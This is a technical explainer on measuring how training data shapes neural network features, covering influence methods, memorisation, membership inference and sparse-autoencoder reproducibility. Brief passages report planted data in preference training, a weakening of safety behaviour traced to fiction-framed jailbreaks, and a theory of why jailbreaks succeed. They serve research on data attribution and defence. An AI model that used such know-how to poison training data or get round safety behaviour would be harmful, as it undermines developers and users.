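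*MathaMAGICal* also reports that rankings of individual pieces of training data did not carry over between runs. With a different seed, batch size or optimiser, the rank correlation was never above 0.09, even for scores that predicted retraining well within their own run. Patterns across types of data did carry over. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts had large effects, both helpful and harmful, in every run. When the researchers deleted all the worked examples from a later stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletion. We may therefore learn little from one run's scores, even accurate ones, about which pieces of data the training procedure depends on in general. To find out, we would have to average the scores over several seeds.

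We could apply MAGIC to a hidden feature by using the feature's value as the measured quantity. Each quantity takes three to five times as much compute as one training run, so a single suspect feature needs far less compute than 4,000 subset runs. Measuring all 512 neurons in a layer would take as much compute as roughly 1,500 to 2,600 training runs for a single seed, whereas the subset runs can be used for every feature in every layer and average over seeds.

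### Responses to a shift in the data

Bayesian influence functions replace the Hessian with random sampling. We make many small random changes to the trained weights, favouring those that keep the training loss low and the weights near their original values. At each sampled set of weights, we record the feature's value and the loss on every training example. The estimate for removing example $i$ is

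$$\phi_{\text{without }i}-\phi_{\text{with }i}\;\approx\;\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\,\phi(w)\big).$$

If the feature tends to weaken when the loss on the one-dog photograph rises, the covariance is negative, which predicts that the feature would weaken without the photograph. This estimate agrees with the classical formula when the loss is bowl-shaped and data is plentiful, but it remains well defined when the Hessian has no inverse.

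Kreer and colleagues report that the method matches the best classical approximations at predicting the results of retraining, though they tested it on losses, not hidden features. Each sample requires a forward pass over all the examples we want to score. Since a forward pass takes about a third of the computation of a training step, 1,000 samples would take about as much computation as 330 passes of training, or two of Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 runs. We can use the same samples for every feature. The result depends on how far the samples are from the trained weights, and no one yet has a rigorous way to choose that distance.

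Susceptibilities use the same mathematics for changes in the whole data source, such as a larger share of computer code in a language model's training text. In Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Structural Inference*, the quantity of interest belongs to one component $C$ of the network, such as an attention head. Let $\phi_C$ be the rise in the overall loss when only that component's weights move, and let $\Delta L$ be the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. The susceptibility is

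$$\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C,\Delta L).$$

A component's susceptibility estimates how a slight shift towards the new data would change how much the component's weights can vary without harming the network. In a language model with 3 million weights, patterns in the susceptibilities separated the induction heads from other heads. The definition also allows $\phi$ to be the value of a feature, but published work has mostly used losses. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), for example, uses only losses.

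In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested susceptibilities by retraining. They identified the pieces of text most closely tied to the induction heads and multiplied that text's weight in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models for each setting. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With the original weight, models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, and with four times the weight they often had three. Few other studies have checked such predictions against the internal structure of retrained networks.

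Their second experiment used strings of brackets. The network had to decide whether each string was properly nested, but the training data contained no strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore score perfectly in training either by checking the nesting or by just counting. Accuracy on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because counting gives the wrong answer on all of them. Across 100 networks, the average accuracy on these strings was 0.31.

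Wang and Murfet then used susceptibilities to choose extra training strings that should favour one rule or the other. Adding strings meant to favour counting reduced the average accuracy to 0.004, as predicted. Adding strings meant to favour nesting raised it to 0.50, but not for the predicted reason. These strings should have made the counting solution more complex, as measured by how tightly the loss constrains the weights, but both solutions became simpler, the nesting solution more so. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear estimate.

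### Predicting which features a dataset will strengthen

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* takes a related approach to preference training, in which a language model learns to favour one of two responses to the same prompt. Before training, Goodfire runs the dataset through the model, records which concepts the model computes for each pair of responses, and predicts which behaviours training will strengthen or weaken. It reports that the predictions explain 90% of the variance in what the model learned ($R^2=0.9$).

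In one test, the researchers planted references to goblins in the preferred responses. After training, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, even in unrelated contexts. The researchers used the method to find the planted pattern and remove its effect. On a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs, they also traced a weakening of safety behaviour to jailbreaks written as fiction. They could only partly correct the model's learned tendency to invent web links.

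Goodfire sells a product based on this work, so an independent replication would be valuable. The method also starts from concepts the model already has, so it can predict that a dataset will strengthen one of them, but not whether a feature would have formed without certain examples. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) approaches similar data from the other direction, using susceptibilities to reduce biases in models that score responses.

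### Gradient coherence

Gradient coherence doesn't predict what would happen if we removed a particular example. It measures how much the examples support one another during training. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$, then Chatterjee and Zielinski define coherence as

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{mean over all pairs } i,j \text{ of } g_i\cdot g_j}{\text{mean over } i \text{ of } \lVert g_i\rVert^2},$$

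where the pairs include each example with itself. For a small step down the average gradient, the numerator is proportional to the fall in the average loss. The denominator is proportional to the fall we would get if every example could take its own separate step. Coherence is therefore 1 when all the gradients are identical.

In the "real" four-example dataset, each gradient has one private part and one common part of equal size. If each part has length 1, an example's dot product with itself is 2 and its dot product with each of the other three is 1. The mean over all pairs is $(2+1+1+1)/4=1.25$, and dividing by the squared length of 2 gives 0.625. In the "random" dataset there is no common part, so the result is $(1+0+0+0)/4=0.25$. Multiplying by the number of examples gives 2.5 and 1, which we can read as the number of examples each example helps, including itself.

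Chatterjee and Zielinski measured this number for 50,000 examples while training a large image network on ImageNet. It peaked at about 40 and stayed around 20 for much of the time the loss was falling. When they replaced the pictures with noise, it usually stayed below 5. They didn't shuffle the labels, so this isn't a direct measurement of the random-label networks discussed earlier.

AlexNet, an older architecture, was an exception. Its coherence on noise also reached 40, although its peak on real pictures was more than twice as high. Measuring each layer separately explained part of this. On noise, coherence in the first layer was about 1, so examples there gave each other almost no support, but high values in the last layers raised the average. To test features, it would make sense to compute coherence over only the weights that feed one neuron. We would have to do this during training,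 because coherence falls back to about 1 by the end on both real and random data.

Experimental evidence also suggests that poorly supported directions cause memorisation. Chatterjee and Zielinski replaced the average gradient of three small batches with their median, weight by weight, which suppresses changes that only one batch supports. When half the training pictures were noise, ordinary training fitted both halves, but training with the median learned the real pictures and not the noise. This reduced the generalisation gap from 77 to 26 percentage points.

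They also prove a bound that links coherence to the gap:

$$\lvert\text{expected gap}\rvert\le\frac{L^2}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}(1+\eta_k\beta)\right]\eta_t\sqrt{2\,(1-\alpha_{t-1})}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples, $\alpha_{t-1}$ is the coherence just before step $t$, and $L$ and $\beta$ limit how steeply the loss and its gradient can change. Higher coherence lowers the bound, especially early in training, because the product magnifies the effect of early steps.

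Chatterjee and Zielinski call the bound "extremely loose" and useful only qualitatively. Measured coherence peaks at 40 among 50,000 examples, which makes $\alpha$ 0.0008 and lowers the square root by only 0.04% compared with no coherence. The bound is therefore almost the same for real pictures and noise, although only the network trained on real pictures generalises.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods with retraining on random subsets. Costs are in training runs where the sources allow it.

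| Method | What it estimates | Cost | Checked against retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset retraining | Average effect of each example on any feature | About 4,000 runs for all features | It is retraining |
| Influence functions | Effect of a slight reweighting near the trained weights | Tens to hundreds of runs on CIFAR-10 for the whole network; 12 to 384 GPU-hours for one unit of a language model | Outputs, with weak agreement; attention heads, for large groups of examples |
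| Unrolled differentiation | Effect of omitting an example from one update | Time proportional to one run | Outputs only |
| MAGIC | Exact response of one run to a slight reweighting | 3 to 5 runs per measured quantity | Outputs only |
| Bayesian influence functions | Response of networks near the trained one | About 2 long runs for 1,000 samples | Outputs only |
| Susceptibilities | Response of a component to a shift in the data source | Sampling around one trained network | Internal structure, in small networks |
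| Goodfire's method | Which existing concepts preference training will strengthen | Less than one run | Behaviour after training |
| Gradient coherence | How much examples support one another | Extra gradient measurements during one run | No; it doesn't predict the effect of a removal |

For a single suspect feature, we could use MAGIC or Bayesian influence functions to shortlist examples, then do a few leave-one-out runs to confirm which of them matter. If the shortlist is empty, we should still retrain without any examples that activate the feature unusually strongly, because the network may have fitted them too closely for a derivative to detect their influence.

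## Running the test on language models

Retraining a small image network takes seconds, so thousands of runs take only hours. Language models take much longer to train, and the practical number of counterfactual runs drops quickly as the models grow.

### What each size allows

We can estimate the computing time from two rules of thumb. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), and about 20 tokens of text per weight is a suitable amount of training data. The table gives times in GPU-hours, assuming that each GPU performs $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second, a realistic rate for a modern data-centre GPU.

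| Weights | Tokens | One run | 16 runs | 128 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 200 million | 0.008 | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| 140 million | 2.8 billion | 1.6 | 26 | 210 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 83 | 1,300 | 11,000 |
| 8 billion | 160 billion | 5,300 | 85,000 | 680,000 |

A crossed design with four versions of the data and four seeds takes 16 runs. Getting a rough score for every training document takes about 128. For a model with a billion weights, on a machine with eight GPUs, the 16 runs would take about a week and the 128 about eight weeks. With 8 billion weights, even the 16 runs would take more than a year. These estimates are on the low side, because small models use a GPU inefficiently and the estimates assume 20 training tokens per weight, while developers often use far more.

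The full test is practical up to a few hundred million weights, and a well-equipped laboratory could run the crossed design at a billion. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes the same obstacle in privacy research, where the strongest tests need dozens of retrained models and are impractical for large architectures.

### Studies that trained many language models

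Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the memorisation score to text, using the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. They trained 400 models of about 112 million weights on each of three collections (web pages, news articles and Wikipedia). Each model was trained on a random quarter of 2.1 million documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. The standard error of a document's score is at most 0.06, and probably much smaller, because each model's score is an average over many tokens.

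Unusual text, such as tables, multilingual passages and documents in capital letters, scored highest. One news item in capitals scored 0.65. A report about a suspended Texas pupil scored 0.28, while two nearly identical notices about stock options scored 0.04. We would expect this pattern if models learn shared templates from many documents, since removing one notice leaves many others like it.

A low score can mean that a model learned the text from other documents, but the hardest documents also scored low because even models trained on them predicted them badly. We should therefore check how well the models predict a document before interpreting its score.

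Each model also made 60 passes through its training data, whereas large language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, which leaves less opportunity to memorise it. Accuracy on new text began to fall after about five passes. By the end of training, the models' accuracy on web pages was 44.2% for training text and 27.9% for new text.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, came closer to ordinary training. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on up to 50 million documents each. Their aim was to infer whether a particular document had been in a model's training data. For each attack they trained 128 comparison models on random halves of a pool of documents, so about 64 had seen any given document and 64 had not. They then computed

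$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(f(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(f(x))},$$

where $f(x)$ is the loss of the model under attack on document $x$. The numerator is the probability density of that loss among comparison models trained with the document, and the denominator is the density among those trained without it. A high ratio suggests that the model trained on the document.

They measured success by the probability that a random training document gets a higher ratio than a random new one. Guessing would give 0.5. When models passed through their data once, with 20 tokens per weight, this probability was between 0.547 and 0.699, and it did not rise steadily with model size. The attack worked better when models trained on the same data more than once. For a model with 44 million weights, the probability was 0.620 after one pass through all its data, but 0.744 after two passes through half of it. For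 a model with 140 million weights, it rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

The probability of correctly identifying a given training document varied across repetitions with different seeds and target models. Its standard deviation averaged 0.14, enough to change the result for many documents. Documents that the model saw late in training were generally easier to identify.

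These results suggest that a document seen once usually has only a small effect on a language model's output. Features that depend on a single document may therefore be rarer than in image networks trained for 160 passes, although an average can hide exceptions. A document can also have a detectable effect on a model that is very unlikely to reproduce its text. Of the 1,000 documents that the attack ranked highest, 713 were training documents, but even the easiest of these to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

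Neither study examined hidden features. Anyone who still has the models could apply the subset method to a feature without training any more models. With 64 models in each group and a feature score between 0 and 1, the difference between the group means would have a standard error of at most 0.09. That is small enough to detect a strong dependence on one document, but not a weak one.

### Using models that others have trained

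Public collections of models can replace some of the runs. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs with new seeds for each of five Pythia models, which have 14 to 410 million weights. With the original runs, this gives ten networks of each size, enough to estimate seed noise for a feature without training anything. The seed changes the starting weights and the order of the data but not the text, so these networks can't be used to measure the effect of changing the text.

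Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built *Hubble* to study that effect. It pairs standard language models with versions trained on the same kind of text plus planted passages, such as book extracts, invented biographies and test questions. The eight main models cover two sizes (1 and 8 billion weights), two amounts of text (100 and 500 billion tokens), and training with or without the planted passages. The models memorised a passage better when it made up a larger share of the training data, and could forget passages that appeared only early in training.

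We could look in *Hubble* for a feature that responds to a planted passage, then check whether it has a counterpart in the standard model. But *Hubble* has only one main model for each combination, so a missing counterpart could be due to the seed. *PolyPythias* varies the seed but keeps the text the same, and *Hubble* does the reverse. We can't combine the two into a crossed design because their models differ in size and training data.

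If we have only one training run, the order of its data can provide a comparison. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, borrowed a method from economics called difference-in-differences. Let $\bar y_{\text{batch}}(t)$ be the model's average performance after step $t$ on the passages that it trains on at step $g$, and $\bar y_{\text{new}}(t)$ its average on passages that it never trains on. For a later step $c$, the estimated effect is

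$$\big[\bar y_{\text{batch}}(c)-\bar y_{\text{batch}}(g-1)\big]-\big[\bar y_{\text{new}}(c)-\bar y_{\text{new}}(g-1)\big].$$

Suppose the loss on the batch falls from 3.0 to 2.6 while the loss on new passages falls from 3.0 to 2.8. The model has improved by 0.2 on text in general, so we attribute the other 0.2 to training on the batch. This assumes that both losses would otherwise have fallen equally, which is reasonable when the order of the data is random. Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger Pythia models, and the trends were similar enough across sizes that small models can help predict memorisation in large ones.

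The same calculation should work for a feature if we replace the loss with the feature's activation. We wouldn't have to match features between networks, but we would need models saved during training and a record of the data order. The estimate is most reliable for a whole batch of passages. It applies to only one run, so it can't show whether a feature would form under another seed.

### Repeated fine-tuning

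Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, so we can do many counterfactual runs. We fine-tune several copies of one model on altered versions of the smaller dataset, much as Dankers and Titov did with their counterfactual twins. The copies start from the same weights and tend to stay close to them, which makes features easier to match across copies. But a feature the original model already had is likely to reappear in every copy, even if it depends on a single document in the original training data, so these runs can test only what fine-tuning added or changed.

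How much new behaviour fine-tuning adds depends on the type of fine-tuning. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the base models they came from. It found directions that induced particular behaviours in a base model, such as checking a result, and used the reasoning model to decide when to apply them. On mathematics problems, this closed about 76% of the performance gap between the two models when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it was trained on another model's worked solutions. Reinforcement learning therefore seems mainly to have taught the models when to use behaviours they already had. In such cases, repeating the fine-tuning would provide little evidence about how the underlying features formed.

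Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change activations on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. For each one, it averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the first five tokens of random web text. Adding this average to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the effect.

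Fine-tuning one copy on medical text and another on recipes could shift their activations differently, making their hidden layers look different even if neither has gained a new feature. Subtracting each neuron's mean removes a shift that is the same for every input, but not one that varies with the token's position. Mixing ordinary text into every version of the training data is a sensible precaution.

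### Matching sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers often study language models through sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. If $h$ is a layer's list of activations, a sparse autoencoder computes

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, and training makes $\hat h$ close to $h$. Each entry of $z$ is one feature in the dictionary. It has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it contributes to the reconstruction.

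The dictionary comes from its own training run, with its own random seed, so a feature can disappear even when the language model hasn't changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often this happens. They trained dictionaries on the same layer of the same model, using the same text in the same order, and changed only the dictionary's starting weights. They then matched the features as follows:

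1. Pair the features of two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity between encoder directions. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
2. Make a second one-to-one pairing using the decoder directions.
3. Count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

Two dictionaries for one layer of a Pythia model with 160 million weights had 32,768 features each and shared 42% of them. Dictionaries of 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. In a comparison of nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

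Smaller dictionaries are often much more reproducible. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, retrained dictionaries of three sizes on a Google model that turns text into lists of numbers for search and comparison. Venhoff and colleagues retrained a 15-feature dictionary on a reasoning model with 7 billion weights. By contrast, Varshini, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, found almost no agreement between dictionaries for a network that designs molecules.

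| Study | Network | Features in dictionary | Matched across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Reasoning model | 15 | 93.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | Text-embedding model | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Text-embedding model | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Text-embedding model | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |
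| Varshini and colleagues | Molecule designer | 1,024 | 0.97% |

The rows all use a cosine threshold of 0.7 but are not strictly comparable. Peng and colleagues matched only decoder directions, which is an easier criterion to meet than requiring the encoder directions to agree too. Varshini and colleagues took each feature's best match without requiring one-to-one pairing, which is easier still. Their average best match had a cosine of 0.237, compared with 0.214 for random dictionaries. The few features above 0.7 were real matches, since no random pair reached 0.5.

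The small amount of data may partly explain that last result. Varshini and colleagues had activations from about 32,000 molecules, whereas researchers usually train dictionaries for language models on hundreds of millions of tokens or more. The dictionary's size can't explain the result, because it had only 1,024 features.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the effect of data directly by training dictionaries on different amounts of activation data from Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion weights. They compared each dictionary with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of dictionary, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's standard rose from 2.2% with 5 million tokens to 16.9% with 25 million and 28.9% with 50 million. Yet the dictionary trained on the least data reconstructed the activations almost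 as well as the one trained on the most, so good reconstruction is not evidence that individual features are reproducible.

The examples also show why the threshold matters. With 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner for 66.6% of features, but only 2.2% passed the full test. In another type of dictionary, both pairings matched a feature for medical vocabulary with one for mathematical expressions and code, although the average cosine was only between 0.4 and 0.6.

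### Do reproducible features work better on new text?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) came closest to answering this question in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a feature with a cosine similarity with it of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

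They then removed features and tested how well the dictionary reconstructed GPT-2's activations, and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token from the reconstruction, on text they had not used to train the dictionaries. Stable features are active on 0.44% of tokens, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did much more damage.

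This links reproducibility to usefulness on new text, but not to generalisation in the sense we need. Removing a feature shows how much it contributes on average. To test whether it generalises, we would also have to compare its contribution on the language model's training text with its contribution on new text. An average can also miss a feature that matters only for a rare subject. No published study seems to have tested whether features that survive changes to a language model's training data work better on new data.

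Each dictionary's unstable features spanned much the same subspace as those of the others, so they are not all noise. Only the individual directions differed, as in the earlier example of two networks with rotated axes. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 true features lay in a two-dimensional subspace. The dictionaries recovered the subspace but divided it up differently, and individual features had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. When a feature has no match, we should therefore check whether a group of features in the other dictionary can represent it.

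Changing the type of dictionary can also reduce instability. Dictionaries that penalise the total size of the activations had almost no unstable features, but they explained 83% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89% for a similarly sparse dictionary that keeps only the 64 largest activations. More training also reduced instability, but about 8% of features were still unstable even after 10 billion tokens.

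As a control, the researchers trained dictionaries on a randomly initialised GPT-2. Most of the stable features disappeared, but automatically generated descriptions could still score well. A high-scoring description is therefore weaker evidence that a feature is real than the feature's reappearance in other dictionaries.

### Separating the dictionary from the network

All these experiments retrained the dictionary but not the network, so they can't show whether the network's own features depend on particular training data. Retraining only the final layer missed most memorisation in image networks for the same reason. Suppose a language model has memorised an unusual poem and has a direction in its activations that responds only to that poem. If we include the poem in the training text for every dictionary, the direction may reappear each time and look stable. If we leave the poem out, the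 dictionary may have no feature for it, but the language model still has the direction.

Training dictionaries on different text doesn't show what the network itself would have learned from different text. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on different collections of text and found that pairs of dictionaries shared 26 to 59% of their features. Some of the differences came from the seeds, and the rest came from the text's effect on what a dictionary finds in a fixed network.

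The theory in the same paper suggests that dictionaries are especially unreliable for the features we most want to test. It assumes that a network's activations are sums of a fixed set of basic features, and proves that, under certain conditions, a dictionary of size $m$ recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i\ge C\sum_{j>m}p_{(j)},$$

where $p_i$ is how often the feature occurs, $p_{(j)}$ is the frequency of the $j$-th most common feature, and $C$ is a constant. Common features are the first to satisfy this condition as dictionaries grow. A feature that responds to one document would be among the last, so its absence from a dictionary is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

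To separate the two kinds of instability, we have to retrain both the network and the dictionary. We could train 16 networks, using four versions of the data and four seeds, and then three dictionaries on each network. All 48 dictionaries should have their own seeds but use the same text, including any documents that only some of the networks trained on. We can't compare directions between different networks because their axes may not correspond. Instead, we would match features by how strongly their activations correlate on a common set of passages, and calculate three averages:

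- $s_1$, the similarity between dictionaries for the same network;
- $s_2$, the similarity between dictionaries for networks with the same data but different seeds;
- $s_3$, the similarity between dictionaries for networks with different data and different seeds.

The gap between $s_1$ and a perfect match is due to the dictionaries. The difference $s_1-s_2$ is the effect of the network's seed, and $s_2-s_3$ is the effect of its data. If the averages are 0.60, 0.45 and 0.42, the data effect is only 0.03.

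For a few suspect features, we can avoid retraining the dictionary. We train one dictionary on the reference run, record a feature's activations on a set of passages, and regress them on the neurons of each counterfactual network to get a score, $R^2$. The score will usually be below 1 even if nothing has changed, because a weighted sum of neurons can't exactly reproduce a feature that is zero on most tokens. But if the score is lower than in repeat runs on the original data, the difference comes from the network and not from a new dictionary.

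## When the verdict is wrong

The test can mislead even with enough runs, careful matching and a baseline for seed noise. A stable feature may still fail once people use the network, and a feature that is missing from other runs may work well.

### Shortcuts survive resampling

A shortcut feature predicts the right answer throughout the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. In Wang and Murfet's bracket networks, described earlier, counting the brackets was enough for every training string. On the kind of string missing from the training data, however, average accuracy was only 0.31, worse than tossing a coin. Those strings are also missing from every random subset of the training set and every fresh sample from the same source. Counting therefore still works on all the resampled data, so resampling does not push a network away from it.

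Ebtekar and colleagues mention image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. Suppose a training set has 1,000 water birds, of which 50 are on land. A random 70% subset contains about 35 of those 50, give or take three, and the chance that it contains none is below one in $10^{26}$. Water remains an excellent clue in every subset, so the background feature keeps reappearing.

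The link between stability and the generalisation gap still holds here, because it concerns new data from the same source. A classifier that looked only at the background would get 95% of that source's water birds right, but only 50% in a place where half the water birds stand on land.

Removing a group of pictures can expose the shortcut. We keep the 50 water birds on land and a random 50 of those on water, and balance the land birds in the same way, so that the background no longer predicts the kind of bird. In a control run, we remove the same numbers of water birds and land birds at random, so the background still predicts the kind. If the output depends on the background feature in the control runs but not in the balanced ones, the feature was a shortcut. We have to check the output as well as the hidden layer, because a network may still compute something about the background without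 using it.

If one hospital stamps its scans and also treats the sickest patients, a feature that detects the stamp will persist when we remove training scans at random but disappear when we remove all of that hospital's scans. If every hospital uses the stamp, removing one hospital at a time won't expose the problem, and we need scans from hospitals outside the dataset.

Both checks require someone to have thought of the right group. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the general problem with an invented word, "saferous", which means safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training, the full data and every subset of it fit "saferous" behaviour exactly as well as safe behaviour. They suggest that most jailbreaks of language models work by breaking such a condition. They argue that if even an ideal learner would make the same mistake from the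 same data, the fault is not in the algorithm. We should then work out what extra knowledge leads us to expect a better answer, and give it to the learner.

### Near-duplicates hide memorisation

In the "random" four-example dataset from the first section, each private weight memorises one example. Suppose we add an exact copy of the first example. If we then remove either copy and retrain, the other still drives that example's private weight to 1, and no prediction changes. A test that leaves out one example at a time would therefore pass a weight that only memorises.

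Subset runs can detect a feature's dependence on a duplicated example, but they divide it among the copies. Suppose a feature forms whenever the training set includes at least one of $k$ copies. A random 70% subset that lacks one copy often still contains another, so the measured influence of each copy is only $0.3^{k-1}$.

| Copies | Influence of each copy | Networks with no copy, out of 4,000 |
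|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 360 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 108 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 32 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 10 |

With 4,000 runs, the standard error of each influence can be as large as 0.017, so four copies are enough to hide the effect. The last column suggests that, if we know which examples are copies, we can fix this without new training by comparing the networks trained on none of them with all the others.

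We can find the copies by listing every training example that activates the feature strongly. This also finds photographs from the same series and documents written from the same template, which a search for exact copies would miss. We then remove all of these examples, retrain, and compare the result with a network retrained after removing the same number of random examples.

A feature that fails this check may still be sound. If we remove all 100 zebra pictures, even a useful zebra detector will disappear. We need zebra pictures from an unrelated source to find out whether the feature recognises zebras or only one series of pictures.

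Duplicates can also spoil held-out data. If a fresh picture is nearly identical to the one it replaces, the swap changes almost nothing. The stability argument assumes independent examples, and two frames taken a second apart are not independent. We should therefore find groups of near-duplicates before splitting the data, and keep each group on one side of every split.

### Equivalent networks with different internals

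Two networks can give the same answers using features that have little in common. For example, a task might have two inputs, each 0 or 1, where the right answer is 1 if exactly one input is 1. Network A has the hidden neurons $h_1=x_1+x_2$ and $h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$, and outputs $h_1-2h_2$. Network B has $g_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$ and $g_2=\max(0,\,x_2-x_1)$, and outputs $g_1+g_2$.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | Output of both |
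|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we use regression to predict $h_1$ and $h_2$ from network B's neurons, $R^2$ is exactly 0 for $h_1$ and 1/3 for $h_2$. Regression can undo any rotation of the axes, so this difference is more basic than the rotated features we met earlier. The outputs are still identical on all four inputs, so nothing is wrong with $h_1$. It is part of one of several good solutions, although we would conclude from the hidden layer alone that it had vanished.

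To recognise such cases, we compare outputs on the same three groups of inputs we used for features. If the networks have found equivalent solutions, they should agree on each group about as often as repeat runs on the original data do. If the missing feature had memorised something, agreement should drop on the inputs that only the reference run trained on. The comparison also needs new inputs, because networks trained on random labels may agree only on their training pictures.

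Agreement is evidence only about the kinds of input we try. For example, when both inputs are 0.5, network A outputs 1 and network B outputs 0. Srinivas makes the related point that two models can agree on infinitely many inputs and still have very different gradients.

Srinivas suggests training networks under constraints, such as smoothness, that would make their internals less arbitrary, but says it's an open question which constraints work best. This might help with future networks, but it can't fix a test of an existing one, because the counterfactual runs have to repeat the original training procedure.

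### Where stability does not explain good performance

A model can also perform well without being stable in the strict sense that many theorems require. Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, studies models that fit their training data perfectly and asks when stability accounts for their success. The analysis follows two training runs with the same random choices and training sets that differ in one example. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance between the two models' predictions after $t$ steps, and suppose that

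$$\Delta_{t+1}\le a_t\Delta_t+b_t .$$

Here $a_t$ is the factor by which a step can stretch or shrink the existing difference, and $b_t$ is the new difference that the altered example adds. The runs start from the same model, so $\Delta_0=0$, and applying the inequality repeatedly gives

$$\Delta_T\le\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1}a_k\Big)b_t .$$

Katende calls the right-hand side a stability certificate. If $b_t$ is always 0.001, the certificate never exceeds 0.01 when $a_t$ is 0.9, but reaches about 2,100 after 1,000 steps when $a_t$ is 1.01.

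Katende proves that a small certificate guarantees a small expected generalisation gap. A second theorem shows that the reverse does not hold, because some models fit their data perfectly and predict almost as well as possible but cannot have a small certificate for typical training sets. The proof uses benign overfitting, which can occur in linear regression with more weights than examples. The model fits the noise in its training answers exactly, but this mostly changes its predictions in directions that new inputs rarely involve. Replacing one example can therefore change some predictions substantially while the average error hardly changes.

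This is consistent with the equation from the first section, in which the expected gap equals average instability, because "predicts well" here means having an error close to the lowest possible, and such a model can still have a large gap. If the answers contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, no model can have an expected squared error below $\sigma^2$ on new data. A model that fits its training data perfectly has a training error of zero, so its expected gap is at least $\sigma^2$, and so is its average instability. A feature that stores noise would correctly fail our test, even if the model performs about as well as any model could.

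Katende's experiments add little to the theorems. They use linear regression with 256 examples, 512 weights and noise of variance 0.0625. Shuffling the labels left the test error at about 0.060 and lowered the certificate only slightly, from 0.022 to 0.018. But the reported figures imply a training error of about 0.0645 with the true labels, so these models had not fitted their data, and the result is weak evidence about models that have.

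Only the runs with the Adam optimiser reached a training error near zero. Their certificate was 28.3 and their test error was 0.220, as we would expect if instability harms generalisation. However, the certificate for Adam uses a cruder estimate than the others, and Katende did not tune Adam's step size.

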